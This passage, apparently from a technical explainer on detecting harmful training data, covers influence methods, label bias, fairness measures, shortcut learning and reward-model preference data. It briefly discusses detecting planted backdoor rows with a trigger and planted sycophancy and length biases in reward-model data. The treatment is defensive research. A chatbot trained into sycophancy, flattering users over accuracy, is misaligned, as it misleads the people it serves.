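All these methods need the gradient or representation of an unwanted output, so they require an example of that output. The developer has one after an incident. For example, the bank has the 20,077 application and can rank its training rows against the approval of that application.

Comparing the case with a similar, acceptable one narrows the search. Suppose the bank's model would have refused the same applicant a loan of 20,000, and the gradient for wrongly approving that loan corresponds to (2, 0) in the earlier table. The three rows' influences on this second approval are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0. Subtracting them from the first set leaves 0, 2.0 and 0, so only the planted row stands out. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted scores in the same way, and for two of their four grammatical constructions the scores did not work well without this step.

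The bank can use the ranking to choose which rows to inspect. If the suspicious rows share a feature, such as the ending, the bank can use it to find others. It then has to retrain the model without these rows and run the 20,077 application again, because a high score doesn't guarantee that deleting a row will help.

Before an incident, the developer can only search for kinds of bad output that they already expect. SafeTulu, for example, relies on a general collection of unsafe answers rather than examples of a particular failure, and the toxicity search works the same way. Both are useful for known types of harm, and the developer can apply them to new data before adding it to a training set.

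Neither approach helps much with a behaviour that nobody has thought of. In the insecure-code test, Reddy and colleagues repeated their measurements on the models before they were fine-tuned on insecure code. The AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.552 on Qwen, and from 0.865 to 0.431 on Mistral, where it was worse than chance. Even this test gave the method an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because the harmful answers came from the models after fine-tuning.

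Backdoors raise the same difficulty. If the bank has no approval that involves the trigger, it might test its rows against an ordinary bad decision, such as the 20,000 loan. The clerk's slip would then score 1.5 and the planted row 0.5, so the bank would investigate the slip instead of the planted row. Even if the bank suspects a backdoor, it can't write a test application that contains the trigger until it guesses the 77.

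## Bias that follows a social group

A bank that suspects a backdoor can look for a mark that the planted rows share, such as the 77. Labelling bias leaves only a gap between the two districts, and the bank can't tell from the gap what caused it.

### Causes and measures of a gap

One cause is *under-representation*, where the file has too few members of a group or too few of its good borrowers. Another is labelling bias, as in row 3. A file can also be accurate but reflect an unjust world. If the bank charges South borrowers higher interest, more of them may default, and the file will record those defaults correctly. Better data collection could fix under-representation, and relabelling could fix labelling bias, but relabelling an accurate record would make it false.

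Researchers measure such gaps with *group fairness measures*. Let $\hat{y} = 1$ mean that the model approves an applicant and $y = 1$ that the applicant repays, and let $N$ and $S$ stand for North and South:

$$\text{selection gap} = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid N) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid S)$$

$$\text{true positive gap} = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, N) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, S)$$

*Demographic parity* requires the selection gap to be zero, so the model must approve the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires the true positive gap to be zero. If the model approves 540 of North's 600 good borrowers and 420 of South's 600, that gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. *Equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates, so the model must also approve the same share of each group's defaulters. A simpler measure compares the two groups' overall error rates, $P(\hat{y} \neq y)$. Of these, only demographic parity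 can be calculated without labels.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of the first two causes. They either randomly removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, and left the test data unchanged. The table gives the true positive gap for four of their data sets.

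| Data set and group | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Flipping a group's labels often had a large effect, whereas removing the group completely usually had little. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of the positives flipped, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of training than when it was included, though most of these differences were within the noise. Adding more South records without checking their labels could therefore widen the gap.

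Deleting the district column wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can often infer the group from other columns. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well a classifier could do this. Its AUROC was 0.93 for women in Adult and above 0.99 in the X-rays, but only 0.68 in Folktables, where flipped labels did the least harm. Removing the columns most closely related to the group reduced the effect of flipped labels.

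### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose the bank trains on repayment records instead of officers' verdicts. It has 1,000 past borrowers from each district, and 60% of each group repaid. But the South branch recorded 200 of its good borrowers as defaulters, so South's recorded repayment rate is 40%. The file would look the same if only 40% of South's borrowers had repaid.

| South borrowers | If the records are wrong | If the records are right |
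|---|---|---|
| Actually repaid | 600 | 400 |
| Repaid but recorded as defaulters | 200 | 0 |
| Recorded as repaid | 400 | 400 |
| Recorded as defaulters | 600 | 600 |

Looking at the borrowers' finances doesn't necessarily help. Let $s(x)$ be the true chance that a South borrower with finances $x$ repays, and $e(x)$ the chance that the branch records such a repayer as a defaulter. The file shows only their combined effect:

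$$\text{recorded rate}(x) = s(x)\,\big(1 - e(x)\big)$$

A recorded repayment rate of 0.6 could mean that 90% repaid and the branch wrongly recorded a third of them as not repaying, or that 60% repaid and the branch made no mistakes. If the branch makes errors only in this direction, the true rate can't be lower than the recorded one. But for South as a whole, the true rate could still be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

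A score calculated only from these records must be the same under both explanations. For example, a neighbour check whose features leave out the district compares South borrowers with North borrowers who have similar finances. It may flag many of the recorded defaults, but it would flag the same rows if the defaults were real. If the features include the district, the check compares South rows mostly with one another, so it misses any cluster that is mostly mislabelled.

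A validation set drawn from the same file has the same fault. About 20 of every 100 South borrowers in it would have a false label. A model that predicted every true outcome would score about 80% on those borrowers, while one that reproduced the branch's errors would score 100%.

The bank needs information from outside the file, such as its ledger of payments received. It could draw 60 of South's 600 recorded defaulters at random and look them up in the ledger. About 20 of the 60 will have repaid if the records are wrong, and none if they are right. The bank could also check against another source, such as a credit agency, provided that source didn't copy the branch's records. Even a correct ledger can't show whether the bank treated South borrowers fairly.

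Fairness measures that use labels have the same weakness. Suppose a model approves exactly the borrowers with a recorded repayment, 600 in North and 400 in South. The gap in true positive rates between North and South is zero when measured against the records. If the records are wrong, the model has refused a third of South's good borrowers and none of North's, so the actual gap is 33 percentage points.

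Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, call this problem a "biased ruler" and show it in a task where a model outlines faces in photographs. They shrank the reference outlines for some of the women, left the men's alone, and measured how much the model's outlines overlapped with the references. When the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in overlap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured on the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured on the original ones.

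Parikh and colleagues then tried to find the bias without the original outlines, by applying confident learning to each pixel and comparing the rates of suspected errors. For women, the rate rose from 3.1% with no shrunken outlines to 15.0% when half were shrunken, while for men it stayed near 3%. The check worked because the model had learned from many correct outlines, so its predictions differed from the shrunken ones. When all the women's outlines were shrunken, the model learned them as normal and the contrast weakened. On a set of skin photographs, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any errors. Biased outlines could explain this, but so could images that are harder to outline.

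Ceccon and colleagues propose a different check, which tests whether a model trained on the doubtful data separates positives from negatives less well in one group. As they flipped more labels, their measure rose in nearly all their data sets, though barely in COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

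### What an assumption can recover

A developer with no outside records can still make progress by assuming something about the groups. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) work out when this succeeds. They assume that the two groups have the same true rate of good outcomes, and that the best possible rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong with the same probability $\eta$ for everyone. They also assume that each member of the disadvantaged group whose true outcome is good has the same chance $\nu$ of being wrongly labeled negative.

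In the bank example, suppose each district has 1,000 borrowers. The best rule approves 750 of them, of whom 525 repay, and refuses 250, of whom 75 repay. The rule is wrong 30% of the time, so $\eta = 0.3$. The branch mislabels a third of South's repayers, so $\nu = 1/3$. The next table shows how often four rules disagree with the bank's records.

| Rule | North | South | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
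| Best rule in both districts | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Best rule in North, refuse all of South | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Refuse everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Approve everyone | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Training for accuracy alone favours the second rule, which refuses every South borrower. Equal opportunity excludes that rule because it approves 87.5% of North's recorded repayers and none of South's. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity even on the false records. It approves 525 of North's 600 recorded repayers and 350 of South's 400, or 87.5% of each group. The branch's errors removed the same fraction of the repayers the rule approves and of those it refuses, so the percentage didn't change.

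Blum and Stangl prove that training with the equal-opportunity constraint recovers the best rule whenever

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. Here $r = 0.5$ and the left side is about 0.17, so the condition holds. A smaller $r$ makes it easier to meet, because the correct records then outweigh the false ones. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to arbitrary data distributions and families of models, provided that the most accurate model in the family is fair and robust.

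Equalized odds doesn't work here. When the best rule approves a repayer whom the branch recorded as a defaulter, the records count it as a false approval, so South's false positive rate looks too high. Demographic parity fails when good South borrowers are missing from the file, because the best rule would then approve a smaller share of the South borrowers who remain. (This kind of under-representation is more harmful than the random removal that Ceccon and colleagues tested, since it lowers the group's recorded rate.)

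Reweighting also works if the labels are the only problem. The bank gives each recorded repayer in South a weight of 2.25. The 400 repayers then count as 900 against 600 defaulters, which returns the repayment rate to 60%. The bank doesn't have to find the 200 false records. But if the file has also lost many of South's defaulters, the recorded rate may already look correct, and reweighting will change nothing.

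All of this holds only if both groups really repay at the same rate. Blum and Stangl point to some crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. A bank would need similar evidence about its own borrowers. If South's true repayment rate is 40%, the same constraint makes the bank's predictions worse.

### Scoring rows by their effect on fairness

Data valuation can score each row by its average effect on a gap between groups, such as a difference in approval rates. The utility should also include accuracy, because a model that approves everyone has no gap. Influence methods can also score rows by their effect on the gap, but the number of approvals changes in jumps as the model's parameters change, so most methods use a smooth substitute, such as the difference in loss between the groups.

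*IFFair*, a reweighting method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, takes the second approach:

1. Train an ordinary model with equal weight on every row.
2. Add up the loss gradients of all the members of each group.
3. Use the influence formula to estimate how deleting each training row would change each group's total loss.
4. Choose the rows that favour the advantaged group and reduce their weights.
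5. Train the model again with the new weights.

The method has two versions, which differ in the fourth step. These invented figures show the estimated changes in loss for three of the bank's rows:

| Deleted row | Change in South's loss | Change in North's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound South applicant labelled "bad" | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| Sound North applicant labelled "good" | +1 | +3 | −2 |
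| Sound South applicant labelled "good" | +4 | +1 | +3 |

IFFair-Uniform selects only rows whose deletion would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the advantaged one. Here, that is the first row. The method gives all selected rows the same new weight, between 0 and 1, and picks the weight that most reduces the fairness gaps without lowering the model's performance by more than a set amount.

IFFair-Diverse chooses every row with a negative difference and gives each its own weight. It reduces the total weight as little as possible while achieving a required share of the possible improvement in fairness and meeting a similar requirement for performance. Removing the first two rows would improve the difference by 6. If the developer requires half of that, the smallest reduction is to lower the first row's weight from 1 to 0.25, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. If the developer requires all of it, the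 method also removes the second row, even though that row is correctly labeled and helps both groups.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets with four fairness measures. With logistic regression, IFFair-Diverse cut the gap by more than half in 19 of the 28 combinations of data set and measure, and they report that no gap grew. On average, the selection gap fell by 54% and the false positive gap (which they call "equality of opportunity", unlike Blum and Stangl) by 82%. With a small neural network on the German credit data, the selection gap between age groups fell from 0.135 to 0.040 and accuracy rose from 76% to 79%. On Adult, the selection gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.173. The network's AUROC for telling good outcomes from bad fell on all seven data sets, by 0.003 to 0.029.

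The German result is uncertain because the data set has only 1,000 people. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, the true positive gap on this data set was 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.13 over ten runs, so a single before-and-after comparison could easily be misleading.

More importantly, IFFair calculates each group's loss from the recorded labels. If most South applicants with sound finances are labelled "bad", deleting another such row may raise South's recorded loss, and the method will then treat the false label as helpful. The tests can't detect this either, because they measure error rates against labels from the same source. IFFair can shrink a gap in the recorded data, but its results don't show that it finds labelling bias.

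### Influence as a detector of false labels

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, used influence to look for the false labels themselves. They took 5,842 handwritten fours and 5,949 nines from MNIST, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small network to tell the two digits apart. They then calculated how much each training image contributed, on average, to the network's errors on test images. To save computation, they kept only the diagonal of the Hessian.

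At a cut-off of 0.5, this score flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. Roughly 1,190 of the 11,791 images had false labels, so the score flagged about 1,070 false labels and 42 correct ones, a precision of 96%.

The method did less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, to negative. The false labels tended to have higher scores, but many correct ones scored highly too. For one misclassified X-ray they examined closely, three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels, which is somewhat better than chance but only a single example. They suggest that the weaker results may be partly due to their approximation, which calculated the Hessian only for the network's last layer.

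The "group" in both tests is a class, such as the nines, not a social group. The false labels fall at random within it, and most of the nines still have the right label, so a neighbour vote might also have done well. The method also needs test images with correct labels, because it starts from the model's mistakes. If a model rightly approved one of the 200 mislabelled borrowers in the bank's file, the approval would look like a mistake, and the method would attribute it to the correct rows that led to the approval.

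### Changing a few labels to test one decision

A refused applicant may care less about the training data as a whole than about whether a biased label caused the refusal. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) search for a *counterfactual data set*, a copy of the training data with a few labels changed so that a model trained on it reaches a different decision about that person.

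Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method ranks the labels in two ways. The first ranking replaces the network with linear regression, whose prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i z_i\, y_i$$

A label with a large $z_i$, positive or negative, has a large effect on the prediction. The second ranking compares which neurons in the real network are active for the applicant and for each training example. The method averages the two scores and keeps only the rows that the developer considers open to doubt, such as refused applicants from the same social group. It then flips the top label, retrains, and checks the decision. If the decision has not changed, it tries more labels, up to a limit.

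Kim and colleagues tested 1,113 people from seven data sets. In the small sets, they allowed one changed label, so they could also try every candidate and count how many people had a solution. In the larger sets, they allowed changes to 0.1% of the labels. The table shows how many people each way of choosing labels found a solution for.

| Data set | People tested | Solutions known to exist | Kim and colleagues' method | Random choice | Nearest examples |
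|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| COMPAS | 200 | not known | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Adult | 200 | not known | 44 | 15 | 15 |

The comparison excludes influence functions because computing them took between about one and 70 hours per person on Student, one of the small datasets.

In the German data, changing a single label could reverse the prediction for 38 of the 182 people, or 21%. Many decisions therefore depend on very few records, but those records aren't necessarily wrong, because flipping a correct label can also reverse a decision. The method is most useful for deciding which records to check. If a South applicant's refusal depends on one old default, the bank can look up that default in its ledger.

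### Testing for a suspected pattern

Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, start from a suspicion about the whole file. The developer writes it as a rule, ideally before looking at the data, such as "if the district is South, then repayment is low". Words like "low" don't have sharp limits, so the method uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can be low to a degree between 0 and 1. Each rule $j$ becomes a function $f_j(x)$, and the method fits an ordinary regression to the labels:

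$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_j(x) + \text{error}$$

A procedure called LASSO removes rules that add little, and a statistical test shows which of the others contribute more than chance would explain. To find the records behind a suspicious rule, the method calculates the rule's share of the prediction for each record $i$:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{|\beta_j f_j(x_i)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k f_k(x_i)|}$$

If three rules contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the prediction for one borrower, the first has a share of 0.5. The software lists the ten records with the highest share for each rule. Rass and Dallinger describe this step as a heuristic with no statistical foundation.

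In a made-up salary dataset, women were given less experience, which lowered their pay indirectly. The software built its own rules and found "if gender is female, then salary is low" to be significant. Depending on the LASSO settings, that rule either appeared directly or was only implied by several others. The share of biased records that the method finds was not reported, so its accuracy as a detector is unknown.

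Rass and Dallinger also tested the Boston Housing data, a set of house prices by neighbourhood. Its column B is $1000(b - 0.63)^2$, where $b$ is the proportion of Black residents, so the highest values belong to neighbourhoods with almost no Black residents. One significant rule linked a high value of B to very low prices (p = 0.02). Rass and Dallinger take B to be the proportion itself and describe the rule as a pattern of racial discrimination, but the rule doesn't support that reading. The result may also be a fluke, because a search through hundreds of automatic rules will produce some p-values this low by chance.

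A rule shows only that a pattern exists, even if someone wrote it in advance and read it correctly. The rule "If the district is South, then repayment is low" would be significant whether the South branch made 200 errors or none.

### Whether a flagged row has to be wrong

The main objection to using these scores to detect bias is that a correct row can also affect a fairness measure. For example, deleting an accurate record of a South borrower's default may narrow the selection gap. IFFair-Diverse can reduce the weight of a correct row that helps both groups, and every label in a counterfactual data set can be false.

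A developer who reweights the data can reply that a row's weight doesn't indicate whether the row is true. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups they had trouble reaching, and this doesn't mean that anyone else answered falsely. Similarly, the weight of 2.25 in the bank's example corrects a proportion without implying that any particular record is false.

This argument is a good defence of reweighting, but it doesn't justify calling the affected rows biased, much less changing their labels. The weights also depend on a claim about the whole group. A weight of 2.25 is right only if South's true repayment rate is 60%. A developer who aims for equal error rates has to trust the labels used to measure those errors. Demographic parity doesn't rely on the labels, but the bank then has to argue that equal approval rates are right in themselves, which it can't establish from the data.

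Under the corrected rule, the bank lends to 750 of the 1,000 South borrowers. If the branch's records were wrong, 525 of them repay and 225 default, the same as in North. If the records were right, only 350 repay and 400 default, which harms those borrowers as well as the bank. The bank should therefore look up those 60 recorded defaulters in the ledger before it chooses the weights.

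## Shortcuts in the data and biased human judgements

Even if every record in the bank's file matched the ledger, a model could still learn a bad rule from it. Suppose the bank once invited its best customers to apply through a new app, so 95% of the app applications in the file are good risks, while most of the paper ones are bad. The model may learn to rate anyone who uses the app as a good risk, and that rule will fail once the app is open to everyone. The way an application arrived is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training set for a reason that will not hold in use.

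A feature can predict an outcome without causing it and still not be a shortcut. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the moon. Moving the water wouldn't brighten the sky, but the correlation is stable, so a model could use one to predict the other. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on whether its correlation with the outcome will hold after training, which the developer can't learn from the dataset.

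The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure how strongly a class $y$ goes with a feature $a$ by

$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

If half the birds are waterbirds, then half the backgrounds are water, and $B$ for waterbirds and water is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With no association, $B$ would be 1. $B$ can only be calculated for a whole set of pictures. A picture of a duck on a lake is a good example of a waterbird, so all the pictures can pass when each is checked individually.

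Average accuracy also hides a model's reliance on shortcuts. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a model on a random tenth of Waterbirds. Its accuracy was 97% on average, but only 62% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This *worst-group accuracy* is the usual measure of reliance on a shortcut.

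### How ordinary scores treat a shortcut

A label check looks for examples that disagree with the others. In the Waterbirds dataset, these include the pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They are the only pictures from which a model could learn that the background is unreliable.

Fazla and Hashemi prove that this happens in a simplified model of network training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples that fit the shortcut, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the shortcut and of the real feature. If

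$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

then early in training the examples that fit the shortcut have a lower expected loss than a coin toss would give, and the examples that break it have a higher one. With $\alpha$ at 95%, the shortcut only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the real feature. At 60%, it would have to be five times as strong. Any score that rises with the loss, including the area under the margin, will then sort the pictures largely by background.

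Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this with EL2N, a score that measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the given label. In their main detection test, EL2N picked out the shortcut-breaking examples much better than chance on all five data sets. They also trained new models on 40% of each data set, choosing that 40% in different ways. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for five of their ten data sets.

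| Data set | Shortcut | Highest EL2N kept | Random 40% | Lowest EL2N kept | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.6 | 58.2 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| Coloured MNIST digits | colour | 87.2 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| MetaShift | background | 78.5 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | co-occurring words | 63.0 | 77.4 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| CelebA hair colour | gender | 38.3 | 58.9 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

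A developer who deletes high-loss examples to remove wrong labels is making a selection similar to the one in the "lowest EL2N" column, though normally deleting much less than 60% of the data. That selection made the shortcut worse in four of these five data sets. Keeping the hardest examples isn't a safe remedy either, as the last two rows show. It also tends to keep wrong labels, because they score highly too. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took the hardest examples from each group in equal numbers, the model did no better than with a random choice from each group, and sometimes did worse.

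Scores based on distances in a pretrained network's feature space mostly failed to separate the two kinds of example on realistic data. They are therefore less risky to use for cleaning data, but they don't help find the shortcut.

Data values have a different weakness. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020), in *DQI*, note that a bias may improve the performance that Data Shapley measures. If the bank's validation set comes from the same file, the app predicts good risks there too, so Data Shapley gives higher values to the rows from which the model learns the shortcut.

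### Filtering by predictability and by properties of text

AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense questions, deletes examples that are too easy to predict. It works in rounds:

1. Turn each example into a list of numbers with a network trained on a small part of the data.
2. Train many simple classifiers, each on a random part of the remaining examples, and have each one predict the examples it did not see.
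3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of those predictions that are right.
4. Delete the highest-scoring examples above a threshold, and start again with the rest.

*WinoGrande* set the threshold for AFLite's score at 0.75 and deleted up to 500 examples per round. This score is nearly the same as the Data-OOB value, but AFLite deletes the highest-scoring examples, while a search for wrong labels deletes the lowest-scoring ones.

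*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, a set of 550,000 sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, and kept 182,000 pairs. The paper's closest measure to worst-group accuracy is HANS, a test built from misleading pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", which share every word although neither implies the other. Training on the kept pairs instead of the full set raised accuracy on the three kinds of misleading pair from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46%, and from 22% to 39%. Training on 182,000 random pairs gave lower accuracy than the full set on all three, so the gain came from the choice of examples. On seven broader categories of test, results rose or fell by less than three points.

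AFLite can't distinguish examples that are predictable because of a shortcut from those that are predictable because the answer is plain, such as a rich applicant with no debts. Filtering can also undo precautions against shortcuts. The questions in *WinoGrande* came in pairs with nearly the same words and opposite answers, which makes single words less likely to give away the answer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) found that AFLite often deleted one question of a pair, leaving slightly more than half of the remaining questions without a partner. A later system reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, even though, according to the same paper, there had been little progress in commonsense reasoning.

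Mishra and colleagues wanted a measure that depends less on any model. Their Data Quality Index has seven components: vocabulary, how often words and phrases recur, similarity between examples, similarity of words within a sentence, similarity between the two sentences of a pair, how often words occur with each label, and similarity between training and test data. The last of these, for instance, is

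$$\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{\sum_{j}\big|\,s_j - s^*\big| + 1}$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity of test example $j$ to its closest training example and $s^*$ is the ideal similarity. If 100 test examples each miss the ideal by 0.2, the component is 100/21, or 4.8. If they miss it by 0.1, it is 9.1. For sentence pairs, the full index has 133 terms, and its authors leave the formula that combines the components to be tuned for each task.

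Mishra and colleagues compared the index with AFLite by checking individual examples for word overlap, word similarity and sentence length. On SNLI, they judged that 47% of the examples AFLite kept should have been deleted, and that 25% of those it deleted should have been kept. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, both figures were about 50%, so the two methods' selections were unrelated. The comparison doesn't show which method was right, because the researchers set the index's thresholds by hand and didn't retrain any models. The index is more useful as feedback to people who are still writing examples, since it shows which property is out of range and they can repair the example instead of deleting it.

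### Scoring by the worst-served group

A developer who knows the groups can look directly for the training rows that harm the worst-served one. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) does this with a *datamodel*, a simple formula that takes the list of rows a model was trained on and predicts how well the model will do on a test example. Each row has a coefficient for each test example, and the prediction is the sum of the coefficients of the included rows. D3M estimates the coefficients from gradients, using a formula related to the influence formula, and averages them over many models.

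D3M then needs a validation set with group labels. It averages the coefficients within each group $g$ to get $\tau_{g,i}$ and combines the groups, giving more weight to those with a high loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Suppose the bank's model has a loss of 1.5 on bad risks who use the app and 0.5 on everyone else. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. A row with coefficients of −0.02 and +0.03 has a score of 0.73 × (−0.02) + 0.27 × 0.03, or about −0.007. D3M deletes every row with a negative score, including this one, even though it helps the larger group more than it harms the smaller one.

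D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 87.2% on Waterbirds, from 45.9% to 90.0% on CelebA hair colour, from 56.7% to 75.6% on a task of judging age from faces, and from 67.2% to 76.0% on sentence pairs. In the age task, it deleted about 10,000 pictures, while equalising the groups would have required deleting 30,000. Many of the deleted pictures had wrong labels, for example in the group "young, with grey hair", so part of the gain came from ordinary label cleaning.

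The method estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of single rows. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) argues that such sums are rarely accurate for groups, and that the rows ranked most influential tend to be near-copies of each other. However, Jain and colleagues retrained after deleting rows, so their results don't depend on the sum being exact.

A second version, AUTO-D3M, doesn't need group labels. It finds the main direction in which test examples differ in the training rows they depend on, and treats the examples at one end as the group the classifier performs poorly on. Jain and colleagues admit that the problem has no general solution, because one can define any classifier's mistakes as a "group" with an accuracy of zero. AUTO-D3M works when the groups that matter also rely on different training data. For the sentence pairs, the researchers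 chose the direction themselves by looking at the examples.

### Newer methods without group labels

Recent methods try to find the shortcut-breaking examples and give them more influence on training. Fazla and Hashemi train two models. After every pass through the data, the first gives more weight to the examples it already finds easy, so it learns little besides the shortcut. The second trains with the first model's log-probabilities added to its own outputs. If the first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water, the loss starts at 0.05 and the second model has little to learn from that example. If the probability is 0.05 for a waterbird on land, the loss starts at 3.0 and stays high until the second model learns to recognise the bird.

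Each example then has two scores, its average loss in each model. A high score from the first model marks an example that breaks the shortcut, and the method keeps these until its quota is full. It fills any remaining places with examples that fit the shortcut, spread over easy and hard birds according to the second score. With 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy rose on all four image sets tested, for instance from 57% to 83% on coloured digits and from 66% to 84% on pictures of cars. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98% to 93%.

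*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) studies a network that has finished training. The network classifies most pictures by a shared rule, the shortcut, but has memorised the exceptions one by one, and the loss no longer separates the two kinds of example. Kumar alters every input in the same fixed way and checks whether the prediction changes, which happens far more often for the exceptions. The test needs two predictions per example. It probably also picks up examples with wrong labels, because a network memorises those too, and giving them more weight would do harm.

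These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent:

| Method | Group labels needed | Ordinary training | With the method | Best result with full group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | validation set only | 57.9 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| AUTO-D3M | none | 57.9 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Fazla and Hashemi | none | 81.2 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Kumar | none | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The third column explains much of the fourth. Fazla and Hashemi's ordinary training gave equal weight to both kinds of bird, and that alone performed slightly better than Kumar's complete method. In Fazla and Hashemi's case, the gain from scoring examples is therefore nearer to 11 points than to 34, and a developer should try equal weighting, the simpler correction, first.

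The choice of examples within each group also matters, not only how many break the shortcut. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects pictures to cover rare visual features, and 18.8% of its Waterbirds selection broke the shortcut, compared with less than 10% for other methods. Randomly selecting pictures with the same group shares raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%, still below the full method. Selecting the hardest pictures in each group, with the same shares, eliminated that gain, giving an accuracy of 52.2%.

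Some popular corrections need a group label for each example, and automatic labels can be inaccurate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that one labelling tool was right for as few as 20% of the examples it assigned to a minority group. Sometimes the training data has no minority-group examples at all. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) tests this case with training sets that omit every picture that breaks the shortcut. Selecting examples from such a set cannot show that the bird matters more than the background, just as selecting rows from the South branch's records could not show who really repaid.

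### Preferences between two answers

Human judgements can contain shortcuts as well. To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A *reward model* learns to score answers from these choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, the reward model's probability that people prefer A is

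$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. The label here is a person's choice, and the chatbot will exploit any feature that reliably wins choices.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, January 2025) studies two such features. *Length bias* is the tendency to prefer the longer answer regardless of quality. *Sycophancy bias* is the tendency to prefer the answer that flatters or agrees with the user, even when it is inaccurate or unhelpful.

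Researchers planted two biases, one toward longer answers and one toward sycophantic answers, in samples of 15,000 choices from Anthropic's public Helpfulness-Harmlessness data. For length, they took 20% of the pairs and switched the label wherever the shorter answer had won, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. For sycophancy, two language models rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the choice if the winner was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which affected 4.17% of the labels. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.62 between two people.

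They then trained a reward model on each sample and used the influence formula to estimate how much each choice raised the model's loss on a trusted reference set. The set for length held 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, and the set for sycophancy held 171 in which the less sycophantic answer was preferred. Compressing each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 cut the time needed for 100,000 pairs from 29 hours to 11.

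| Method | Length: AUROC | Length: AUPRC | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
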